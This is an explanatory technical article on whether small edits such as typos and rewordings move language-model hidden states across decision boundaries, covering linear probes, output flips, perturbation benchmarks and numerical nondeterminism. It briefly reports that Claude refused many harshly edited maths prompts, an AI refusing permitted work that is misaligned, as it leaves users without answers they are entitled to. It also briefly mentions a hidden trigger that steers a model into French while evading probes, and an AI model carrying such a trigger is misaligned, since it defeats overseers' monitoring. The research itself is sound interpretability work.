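# Do small input edits push a language model's hidden states across a decision boundary? Linear probes, PCA projection and misleading geometry

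## Hidden states, decision boundaries and small edits

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Its answers can depend on details of wording that a human reader would ignore, such as a misspelt word, a synonym or a doubled space. Some researchers measure how often such small edits change the answer. Others examine the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes between the text and the answer, and ask whether an edit moved them from a region associated with one answer to a region associated with another. These researchers call the border between two such regions a decision boundary, a term from the statistics of classification, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

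Whether an edit changes a model's answer gives little information about what the edit did inside the model. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models dictionary definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, here "cygnet". They kept only the definitions that each model got right, then inserted one random letter or digit into the most important word, producing inputs like "a youneg swan". Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.86 for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 and to 0.95 for the largest. These figures don't show why some answers changed and others didn't. They also don't distinguish an edit that the network corrected at once from one that nearly changed the answer, because the model outputs the same word in both cases. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*,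 similarly argue that sensitivity scores calculated from outputs do little to explain why prompts with the same meaning get different answers.

### From text to next-token scores

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Tsuji and colleagues, "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, reports that those which keep whole words together tend to be more affected by typos, since a typo such as "doctro" for "doctor" breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces throughout cut the damaged text more consistently. A small edit can therefore change both which tokens the model receives and how many. Comparing the original and edited prompts at their last token avoids the resulting mismatch in positions.

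Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Every layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The vector's length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

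A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token after a given layer. A prompt produces one per token per layer, so a study has to choose which to analyze. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the last prompt token's state at every depth. Its model has 28 layers, so each question gives 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers, including the embedding. The last token is the usual choice because tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so no earlier position has access to the whole prompt. Each hidden state is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. If the clean input gives the point h and the edited input gives h′, the displacement is h′ − h.

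The model predicts the next token from the last position's final hidden state. In the notation of *Learning to Read Out* (2026), the network normalises that state and multiplies it by a readout matrix, which holds one row of weights, u, for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit:

z_i = u_i · h

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 0.7 higher than another's is about twice as likely (e^0.7 ≈ 2.0).

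Answers that run over several tokens complicate the bookkeeping, which is one attraction of multiple-choice questions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, compare the logits of the letters A, B, C and D immediately after the prompt. Their answer margin is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of its strongest rival, so it is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. Suppose the question is "What is the name for a young swan?", with option A "cygnet" and option B "gosling", and suppose the model gives A a logit of 14.2 and B a logit of 13.1. The answer margin is 1.1. If the version with "youneg" yields 13.0 and 13.4, the margin is −0.4 and the answer has flipped. (These numbers are invented.)

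### Linear classifiers, hyperplanes and signed distance

To say that a hidden state lies on one side or the other of something, researchers need a dividing surface, and the simplest one comes from a linear classifier. It consists of a weight vector w, as long as the hidden state, and a single number b. The classifier computes the score

s = w · h + b

and assigns h to one class if s is positive and to the other if s is negative. The points where s is exactly zero form a hyperplane: a line if the space has two dimensions, a plane if it has three, and the flat equivalent in 2,048. Carnegie Mellon's *Linear Classifiers and the Perceptron Algorithm* (2009), a set of lecture notes, gives the geometry. The vector w points at right angles to the hyperplane and so fixes its orientation, while b fixes how far it lies from the origin.

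The raw score is a poor measure of distance, because multiplying w and b by the same positive constant changes every score and no classification. Dividing by the length of w removes the problem. The signed distance of h from the hyperplane is

(w · h + b) / ||w||

where ||w|| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Take a toy space of two dimensions with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so that ||w|| = 5. A clean input with h = (3, 1) has a score of 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 and a signed distance of 1.6. An edited input with h′ = (1, 0) has a score of −2 and a signed distance of −0.4. The sign has changed, and that change of sign is what "crossing" means. Doubling w and b would have doubled both scores and left both distances alone.

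A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden states with labels such as "true statement" and "false statement". Many studies use AUROC to report how well a probe separates the two classes. Google's teaching page *Classification* defines AUROC as the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for pure guessing. If a typo probe scores two misspelt inputs at 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones at 0.6 and 0.1, the misspelt input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged but moves the hyperplane where the score is zero. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that this hyperplane is well placed.

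### Three things called a decision boundary

The *probe boundary* is the hyperplane of a linear probe. Its position depends on the researcher's choice of labels, training examples and fitting method. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probe accuracy well above the baseline implies that some hyperplane separates hidden states by the property at that layer, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that direction.

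A probe can also miss a signal that influences the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a trigger that makes a model produce French. Probes that distinguish French from English classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. Between layers 17 and 26, however, they did not detect the trigger, even though interventions showed that its signal was present and influencing the model. The paper suggests that the signal lies at right angles to the direction that separates ordinary French from English. A follow-up test could not settle this, because the ordinary French direction was poorly defined at those layers.

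The *output boundary* is the set of inputs, or of hidden states, for which the model's two top answers have equal logits. It depends on the model alone, not on a trained probe. For the swan question, it is where A and B tie and the answer margin is zero. At the end of the network this boundary is flat, like a linear probe's, because z_A = z_B exactly when (u_A − u_B) · h = 0, which is the equation of a hyperplane for the normalised final state. At earlier depths the remaining layers are nonlinear, so the set of ties will in general be curved. A flat probe boundary at layer 15 therefore has no particular reason to coincide with it. Distance from the output boundary is related to how often answers flip. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, sorted examples by the size of their answer margin before adding an irrelevant passage. Across the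 models and benchmarks in the study, flip rates were highest where the margin was small and fell as it grew.

The third use of the term refers to *sharp transitions* that appear when researchers vary a hidden state directly instead of editing the text. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's hidden state after the first layer for two prompts, then moved from one state, A, to the other, B, in small steps along the line A + α(B − A). At each step, they ran the rest of the network and measured how far its final state had moved. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output of a small Qwen2 model hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a roughly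 even rate. They interpret this to mean that the space contains stable regions with abrupt edges, and that prompts with similar continuations share a region.

Untrained networks showed no such edges, and the jumps grew sharper with training and with model size. The pattern also appeared in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did find flat stretches of this kind in six open models, including Gemma-2-9B, but they used a different method. They rotated the hidden state towards a chosen direction and measured the response near the end of the network. How far they could rotate it before the output changed depended on the direction. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, report that the hidden states of pairs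 of real text passages are separated by barriers, regions that the following layers stretch apart. They found no such barriers between artificial states with the same overall statistics.

Like the output boundary, a sharp transition is a property of the network, but it need not involve a tie between two answers a researcher is comparing. The next-token distribution can change abruptly while answer A remains more likely than answer B, and B can overtake A where the distribution changes gradually.

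### Moved, crossed, caused

Suppose the model answers "A" to the clean swan question and "B" to the one with "youneg". A researcher who has recorded both runs might claim that the typo moved the hidden state, that it moved the state across a boundary, and that the crossing caused the wrong answer, but each claim needs separate evidence.

Showing that an edit moves a hidden state is easy but not very informative, because different tokens almost always produce a different vector. It is more useful to compare edits that change the answer with edits that don't. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) made this comparison for typing errors in the individual letters that make up Korean syllable blocks. In four models, the hidden states of misspelt questions shifted in a common direction, distinct from the direction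 that separates clean questions the model gets right from clean questions it gets wrong. They shifted whether or not the model went on to answer correctly, so the shift was a sign of a typo rather than of a wrong answer. A probe could tell misspelt from clean inputs with an average AUROC between 0.905 and 0.943, depending on the model, even for kinds of typo absent from its training data.

An edit crosses a stated boundary only if the signed distance to it changes sign, and a long displacement does not guarantee that. In the toy space above, the edit from (3, 1) to (1, 0) is about 2.2 long and crosses the hyperplane. A displacement of (4, −3) from the same starting point is 5 long but runs parallel to the hyperplane, since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so the signed distance stays at 1.6. Hu and colleagues point out that in real cases, too, two rewrites can both move the hidden state a long way while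 only one changes the answer. A claim of crossing is also only as reliable as the boundary. If the probe classifies new examples poorly, a change of sign in its score means little.

Showing that a boundary crossing causes a wrong answer requires an intervention, because the typo could cause both independently. The standard tool is patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run to see how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prompted a model to judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then swapped in hidden states from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They swapped one token position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the output from FALSE towards TRUE. The states that mattered fell into three groups: over the city name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt.

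For the swan question, the equivalent test restores the clean state h at one layer of the run with the typo. If the answer returns to "A", the error depended on something in that layer's hidden state. This doesn't show that the crossing mattered, because restoring the whole vector undoes every difference, including those parallel to the probe boundary. To show that the crossing caused the error, a researcher has to move the state across the boundary and back while holding the rest of it fixed, and compare the effect with pushes of the same size in other directions.

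Such experiments need a model whose internal vectors a researcher can read and overwrite. Outside the large AI companies, that mostly means open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models in the studies above range from under a billion to 70 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot test in this way whether the largest commercial systems have the same geometry.

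## Designing small edits and counting output flips

An output flip occurs when a model gives different answers to the clean input and the edited input. The number of flips measures the effect of the edits only if each edit leaves the correct answer unchanged and the model repeats its answer when the same input is run again. Either condition may fail.

### Edits that should leave the answer alone

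IBM's software library *perturber* (Tran, 2026) groups 68 edits into eleven families. One family changes words, with typos, split and merged words, dropped apostrophes and synonyms. Others change capitalisation, spacing or quotation marks. The paraphrasing family uses a language model to rearrange sentence structure, or to translate the text into another language and back. Most of the edits are meant to leave the meaning unchanged for a human reader.

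Tiny edits can change a model's answer. Tran's examples come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One model correctly picked wind as the option that is not a form of precipitation, then picked snow when "Which of the following" became "Which off the following". On a question about which object is opaque, a few doubled spaces changed the answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows. Tran chose these cases because the answer flipped, so they don't show how common flips are.

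Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many answers an edit changes, because an edit can break some answers and repair others. Swapping in confusable words, such as "off" for "of", lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over 1,172 questions, or about ten questions, but changed around fifty answers on each model. Thirty broken answers and twenty repaired ones, for instance, would produce those figures.

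*RUPBench* (Wang and Zhao, 2024) applied nine edits to 15 sets of reasoning questions, and Hu and colleagues later reused six of the edits. Two change only the sentence structure, turning "The dog chased the cat" into "It was the dog that chased the cat" (an it-cleft) or "What the dog chased was the cat" (a wh-cleft). A third, the compound rewrite, inserts conjunctions such as "although" and quantifiers such as "several". The other three add text that is irrelevant to the answer. A red herring edit adds a plausible statement, a checklist edit adds a web address or social-media handle, and a stress edit adds a phrase such as "and true is true".

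Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, gives each edit a size between 0 and 1:

size = 1 − 2M / T

Here M is the number of characters that match between the two texts and T is their combined length. "What is the name for a young swan?" has 34 characters. Misspelling "young" as "youneg" brings it to 35, and all 34 original characters still match, so the edit's size is 1 − 68/69, or about 0.014. The formula compares only characters, so it doesn't measure whether an edit changes the question's meaning. For most kinds of rewrite, Golsefid also used a language model to check that the new text still implied the original. She recorded each edit's actual size because the model that generated the edits did not always produce the size she asked for.

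### Edits that should change the answer

If a model ignored half of each question, edits to that half would never change its answer. Detecting this requires small edits that change the correct answer. If "a young swan" becomes "a young goose", the correct option moves from A, "cygnet", to B, "gosling", and a model that still answers A has failed to respond to the edit. In program code, changing a single character can change the correct answer.

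Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, introduced the use of such edits to measure a decision boundary close to one input. They define the local decision boundary around an input x as

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is a sample of the inputs x′ within a distance ε of x, each with its correct label y′. The sampled inputs usually have a different label from x. The distance d has no formula, so researchers who knew each dataset well wrote the edits by hand and judged what counted as close.

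This boundary separates inputs with different correct answers, regardless of how any model responds, while the output boundary depends on the model. A contrast set reveals places where the two disagree. One of the ten datasets asks whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs, and a typical edit changes "two" dogs to "three". The model's accuracy on this dataset fell from 76.4% on the original test to 61.1% on the edited examples. It got every example right, including the original, in only 30.1% of the sets, a stricter measure that Gardner and colleagues call contrast consistency. On film reviews, where the edits turned negative reviews positive or the reverse, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored about 94% on both versions. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

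A contrast set can show that a model's boundary is in the wrong place near some input, but it can't confirm that the boundary is right, because no set can include every nearby question.

More recent work uses variants of the idea. *MATH-Perturb* has 279 hard mathematics problems edited so that the original method of solution still works, and 279 edited so that it fails. One of Golsefid's families of edits makes a question unanswerable, for example by adding an impossible premise, and the right response is to say that it can't be answered. All four models she tested tended to calculate an answer anyway.

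If a probe boundary separates answer A from answer B, a rewording should leave the hidden states h and h′ on the same side, and a contrast edit should put them on opposite sides. An experiment that uses only rewordings tests only the first prediction.

### Six rewrites of 500 exam questions

Hu and colleagues took 500 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and paired each with its six *RUPBench* rewrites. The rewrites existed before they ran any model, so the choice of rewrites could not depend on which ones caused errors. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in the original wording. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, answered 399 correctly and failed on 193 of their 2,394 rewrites (8.1%). Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 428 correctly and failed on 185 of 2,568 rewrites (7.2%).

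This rule counts only inputs that the model first answered correctly, so every flip is an error. Because it excludes wrong answers that a rewrite might have corrected, random variation in the answers can only appear as added errors.

For each type of rewrite, the table gives the failure rate and how many of the 100 rewrites passed a later audit of their meaning.

| Rewrite | Failures, Qwen3-32B | Failures, Gemma 4 31B | Passed audit |
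|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.0% | 7.2% | 100 |
| Stress | 7.3% | 5.8% | 100 |
| Red herring | 7.8% | 5.4% | 61 |
| Compound | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0 |
| It-cleft | 9.5% | 9.8% | 0 |
| Wh-cleft | 11.8% | 10.1% | 0 |

The clefts did the most damage in both models, and the compound rewrites did the least. Wang and Zhao had found the same contrast in other models.

Whether a rewrite causes a failure also depends on the order of the answer options. In a later experiment with Qwen3-32B, Hu and colleagues used ReClor, a set of logic questions from standardised tests, and showed each question with its four options in four rotated orders. They first removed rewrites whose wording depended on the order. Of 538 rewrites of questions that the model got right in every order, 32 caused a failure in at least one order. Of those 32, 28 caused a failure in exactly one order and none in all four. An experiment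 that uses only one order can't detect this dependence.

Flip rates from open-weight models may also overstate the problem for the strongest commercial ones. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 automatic edits to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The edits include ciphers and reversed text, according to Golsefid, so they are much harsher than a typo. Leading commercial models largely withstood them, except that Claude refused many of the edited prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the edits.

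### Did the rewrites keep the task?

A changed answer is an error only if the original correct answer still applies to the edited question. Wang and Zhao had ten people review their edited questions, rewrite unreadable ones and accept an edit when at least six approved. Hu and colleagues later ran a stricter, AI-assisted audit of 100 questions and all six rewrites of each. The audit checked for changes to negation, quantities, conditions and who did what to whom, using the options and the correct answer but no model's responses. It accepted every checklist and stress rewrite and 61 of the red herrings, and rejected all the compound, it-cleft and wh-cleft rewrites. Compound rewrites are risky because inserting "several" can change a question's meaning.

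They then tested whether the doubtful rewrites had distorted their failure predictor, a score that combines the answer margin with hidden-state measurements. Qwen3-32B had answered 84 of the audited questions correctly, which gave 504 rewrites. The predictor's AUROC was 0.957 on all of them, 0.953 on the 221 accepted ones and 0.961 on the 283 rejected ones. Failure rates were also similar, at 8.6% for accepted rewrites and 7.4% for rejected ones. If altered meaning had caused most of the failures, the rejected rewrites should have failed more often. However, the accepted group contains only 19 failures. Hu and colleagues had also fitted the predictor to data that included these rewrites, so the comparison checks sensitivity to the audit but does not test the predictor on new questions.

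The audit labels are weak evidence. An earlier stage of annotation assigned default verdicts and then overrode specified exceptions, so a filled-in label doesn't prove that any person or model compared that pair. For the option-order experiment, the same Qwen model wrote and reviewed the ReClor rewrites, passing 702 of 746 candidates. A model reviewing its own text will tend to miss its own mistakes.

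Tran's results show the same risk with a different judge model. It rated 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning as equivalent, against 15% of those designed to change the content, but it also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". AI screening can remove many bad rewrites, but it can't guarantee that the rest keep the original meaning. Hu and colleagues list an independent blinded review as future work.

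### Flips without an edit

Some output flips may not come from the edit, because a model's answer can change even when the prompt stays the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions depends on the hardware and the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models in 12 set-ups that differed only in the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size. The models always chose the most likely token, which many people expect to give repeatable output. In one case, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another set-up, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" and the text diverged from there. For one reasoning model on AIME problems, accuracy varied across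 the set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared when the models used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit format.

The gap between the top two logits largely determines which answers are at risk of flipping. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on 32,640 next-token predictions, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, all among the 4.3% of predictions where the gap was below 0.05. In another run with bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, 320 predictions changed, and with 32-bit numbers none did. In bfloat16, logits between 8 and 16 can only take values 0.0625 apart. The swan question's logits of 14.2 and 13.1 would become 14.1875 and 13.125, and two options closer together than 0.0625 could come out exactly equal. Hu and colleagues,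 who ran Qwen3-32B in bfloat16, counted eight exact ties alongside 37 failures in the 2,152 runs of their option-order experiment.

In April 2026, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined what happens at a near tie. They shifted the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by amounts far smaller than any change of word, and found three regimes:

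- The smallest shifts vanished in rounding and left the output identical to the last bit.
- Slightly larger ones survived, and the layers amplified them erratically.
- At larger scales, real differences between inputs outweighed the rounding errors.

More precise number formats moved the thresholds between the regimes but did not remove them. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues then constructed an embedding at which the top two tokens were almost tied, and varied it over a grid with steps of 10⁻¹⁰. The top token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points, and the grid contained about 800 separate regions.

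Changing a word is a much larger shift than any of these rounding differences, so rounding rarely matters while one answer has a clear lead. When an edit or the question itself leaves two answers nearly tied, rounding decides which side of the output boundary an input falls on, so the boundary no longer behaves like a clean surface.

The natural control is to rerun the unedited prompts and count how many flip. An exact repeat is not enough. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no flips when they ran each text alone a second time, because the same arithmetic gave the same result. The rerun has to vary whatever varies in the experiment, such as batch size. This includes prompt length, since edits often add tokens. In one test, batches of 8 or 16 changed more than half of the logit gaps for texts of 384 tokens and none for texts of 512. A longer edited prompt can therefore go through different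 arithmetic than the clean one. In a made-up example where 2% of clean prompts flip in such a rerun and 8% flip after a typo, about 6 points can be attributed to the typo. Running every prompt alone with 32-bit numbers removes much of the problem but takes more memory and time.

### Counting questions instead of rewrites

The 2,394 rewrites for Qwen3-32B come from 399 questions, with six rewrites each. They are not independent tests, because some questions are fragile however someone rewords them. If each rewrite had an independent 8.1% chance of failing, about 158 questions would have failed at least once. The failures were instead clustered in 93 questions, which failed about twice each on average.

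Treating clustered results as independent makes them look more precise than they are. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples questions, as Hu and colleagues do:

1. Draw 399 questions at random from the 399, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Bring along all six rewrites of each question drawn.
3. Recalculate the failure rate, or the AUROC, on this new sample.
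4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The counts reported by Hu and colleagues are detailed enough to estimate how grouping rewrites by question changes the confidence interval. If the 2,394 rewrites were independent, the 95% interval for Qwen3-32B's failure rate would run from about 7.0% to 9.2%. Grouping them by question widens it to about 6.3% to 9.8%. Rotated option orders and repeated runs of one question also need to be grouped by question, because they add measurements without adding questions.

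Clustering also affects how to split data for training and testing a predictor. If five rewrites of a question are in the training data and the sixth is in the test data, the predictor can score well by recognising that the question is fragile. Hu and colleagues therefore kept all rewrites of a test question out of training. In their strictest test, they also kept one type of rewrite out of training, so the predictor had to handle both new questions and an unfamiliar kind of edit.

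## Using a linear probe as the boundary

A researcher can see an output flip in the model's answers, but must define a boundary before checking whether a hidden state has crossed it. The usual method is to train a linear probe on clean inputs, keep it fixed, and check which side of its hyperplane each edited input's hidden state falls on. Several choices in this procedure can change the result.

### Training the probe

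The researcher first picks a token position and a layer. The usual position is the last prompt token, and Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) found some support for it in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*. They trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from questions that ask for information. In early layers, a simple probe did about equally well on the last token's hidden state and on the average over all tokens, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, the probe reached about 0.8 on the last token and generally did worse on the average.

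Researchers often train a probe at every layer and keep the best one. The best layer can depend on the topic as well as the model. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes to separate true statements from others. In the 28-layer Gemma 7B, the best layer was 14 for statements about where cities are, 19 for what drugs treat and 17 for what words mean. If the layer is chosen by its test score, luck can inflate that score, so the layer has to be chosen using other data. *Why2Speak* (2026), for example, selects the layer using only the training split.

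The researcher then records hidden states with their labels and splits them into training and test data by question, not by row. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes two probes that predicted which of two replies people preferred. Splitting by row gave both misleading scores. The first probe used the difference between the two replies' hidden states, and each difference appeared twice, the second time with its sign and label reversed. The test set therefore contained mirror images of training rows, and the probe scored 84.5%. The second probe classified single replies, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training data. It had learned features of the shared conversation, so it tended to give each test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong because the two replies had opposite labels. It scored 21.75%, far below chance.

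Such leaks can also distort the choice of layer. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), accuracy at layer 8 was 24% when the data was split by row and 56% when it was split by example.

If the probe was trained on the clean version of a question, the fit has pushed the hyperplane away from that point. The edited version doesn't fully benefit from this shift, so some crossings will come from overfitting and not from the edit. An edit experiment should count crossings only on questions whose wordings were all left out of the probe's training data.

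Many researchers rescale each dimension of the hidden state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before fitting a probe. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains that probes usually carry a penalty on large weights, and without rescaling, the dimensions with the most variance would dominate that penalty. That study calculates the means and standard deviations on the training data and applies them to every later input. Reusing the training values matters for edited inputs because, if typos shift all hidden states in a common direction, as Lee and Lee found for Korean, rescaling the misspelt inputs by their own mean would erase the shift.

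Three methods of fitting are common. The simplest takes the average hidden state of each class and subtracts one from the other:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The other two search for the w and b that minimise a loss, which is a measure of error added up over the training examples. With y = +1 for one class, −1 for the other and s for the probe's score, they are:

- logistic regression: log(1 + exp(−y·s))
- maximum-margin (hinge loss): max(0, 1 − y·s)

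An example on the right side with a score of 3 has a logistic loss of 0.05 and a hinge loss of 0. At a score of 0.5 the losses are 0.47 and 0.5. Under both losses, examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it therefore affect the fit most, while a difference of means gives every example equal weight. With the usual penalty on the length of w, minimising the hinge loss favours the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

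Logistic regression and hinge loss often find the same boundary. In the rhetorical-question study, the cosine similarity between their weight vectors was close to 1 at every layer (the cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles). The difference of means pointed in a different direction, and its cosine with the trained probes was mostly below 0.7 on one dataset and about 0.5 on the other.

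The difference of means gives a direction but no threshold. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) puts the threshold midway between the average scores of the two classes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on 50 validation examples. Each example changes accuracy by two percentage points, so a range of thresholds will often be nearly tied. Choosing a different threshold from that range changes the number of crossings but not the AUROC.

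### The crossing test

With w and b fixed, the researcher scores the clean state h and the edited state h′ and checks whether the sign changes. The two signed distances are related by

distance(h′) = distance(h) + w · (h′ − h) / ||w||

so the only part of the displacement that counts is the part along w.

With w = (3, 4) and b = −5 again, a clean state at h = (2, 1) has a score of 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and a signed distance of 1. An edit that displaces the state by (−1, −1) changes the distance by (−3 − 4)/5 = −1.4, to −0.4, so the state crosses the boundary. A displacement of (4, −3) is more than three times as long but runs parallel to the hyperplane, so the distance stays at 1. The shortest displacement that reaches the boundary has length 1 and points directly opposite to w. In a real model, with thousands of hidden dimensions, we have to measure how much of an edit's displacement lies along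 w.

The crossing rate is the number of crossings divided by the number of clean–edited pairs. It can be much larger than the drop in the probe's accuracy because crossings in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy, as output flips do.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how probe classifications change when the batch size or number format changes but the text does not. He trained 768 probes on three open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to classify film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not. Changes in accuracy understated the number of changed classifications by a factor of two to nine.

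His results also give a noise floor for crossing rates. At the last prompt token, 0.076% of classifications changed. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none changed in 201,960 comparisons. A crossing rate of several per cent at the last prompt token is therefore far above rounding noise. The floor is much higher for hidden states taken from text the model generates, because rounding sometimes changed a generated word and the hidden states then came from different text. Where the two runs' words had diverged, 12.9% of classifications changed.

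Edits can move individual inputs across a probe's threshold while leaving its ranking of inputs largely unchanged. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that ordinary typing errors barely changed a fixed probe's AUROC but moved noticeably more inputs across its threshold.

### Many boundaries fit the same data

The boundary w = (3, 4), b = −5 was chosen arbitrarily. Suppose the training data are two positive points, (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two negative points, (0, 0) and (0, 1). That boundary classifies all four correctly, but so do the maximum-margin boundary, w = (1, 1) with b = −2, and the difference of means, w = (1.5, 1), with the threshold set midway at b = −2.125. An edit of (−0.5, −1) moves a clean state at (2, 1) to (1.5, 0), which the first two boundaries classify as negative and the third as positive.

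| Boundary | Distance, clean | Distance, edited | Crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = (3, 4), b = −5 | 1.00 | −0.10 | Yes |
| Maximum margin | 0.71 | −0.35 | Yes |
| Difference of means | 1.04 | 0.07 | No |

All three probes have perfect training accuracy, so we can't use the training data to tell which is right about whether the edit crosses the boundary. More data would narrow the choice in two dimensions. But a real hidden state has so many dimensions that a linear probe can fit the training data perfectly even when the labels are random.

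A hyperplane in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights in w and the bias b. Each training point h adds one equation, w · h + b = +1 or −1, depending on its label. If there are at most d + 1 points and they are in general position (in two dimensions, no three on a line; in three, no four on a plane), these equations have a solution for every labelling, so a hyperplane can always separate the classes. In two dimensions, a line can separate any three points that are not collinear, however they are labelled. With four points, some labellings can't be separated. For example, no line separates the corners of a square if each diagonal pair shares a label and the two pairs have different labels.

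With more points, a hyperplane can separate only some of the possible labellings. Thomas Cover worked out the share in 1965, and a set of university notes, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives an approximation for it. For hidden states of 2,048 numbers, counting b as one more dimension, the share is about 94% for 4,000 points, 50% for 4,098 and 6% for 4,200. So a probe can usually fit labels assigned by coin toss when there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions.

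Many probing studies are well inside that range. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses 600 hidden states of 2,560 numbers at each layer, 480 of them for training. A hyperplane could separate those 480 points under any labels, so only the score on held-out pairs is informative. Yao and colleagues first reduced each hidden state to 64 numbers with PCA. Their smaller dataset has 384 training examples, about six times the number of dimensions, and a hyperplane can separate almost no random labelling of that many points.

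### Control tasks

Held-out data guard against fitting noise, but a probe can also do well on held-out data by learning the wrong thing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones that follow a fixed rule, such as the same random label for every occurrence of a word. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so any success belongs to the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting measure:

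selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, and most of its success could be memorisation. One reason to prefer linear probes is that they were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy when Hewitt and Liang probed for parts of speech. But van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolyPythias* that probes trained with the standard loss alone can map random representations to the correct labels, so they add a penalty that keeps the probe simple.

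The control has to match the shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so any remaining advantage for the real probe must come from something other than position. All 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on kept an advantage, averaging 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

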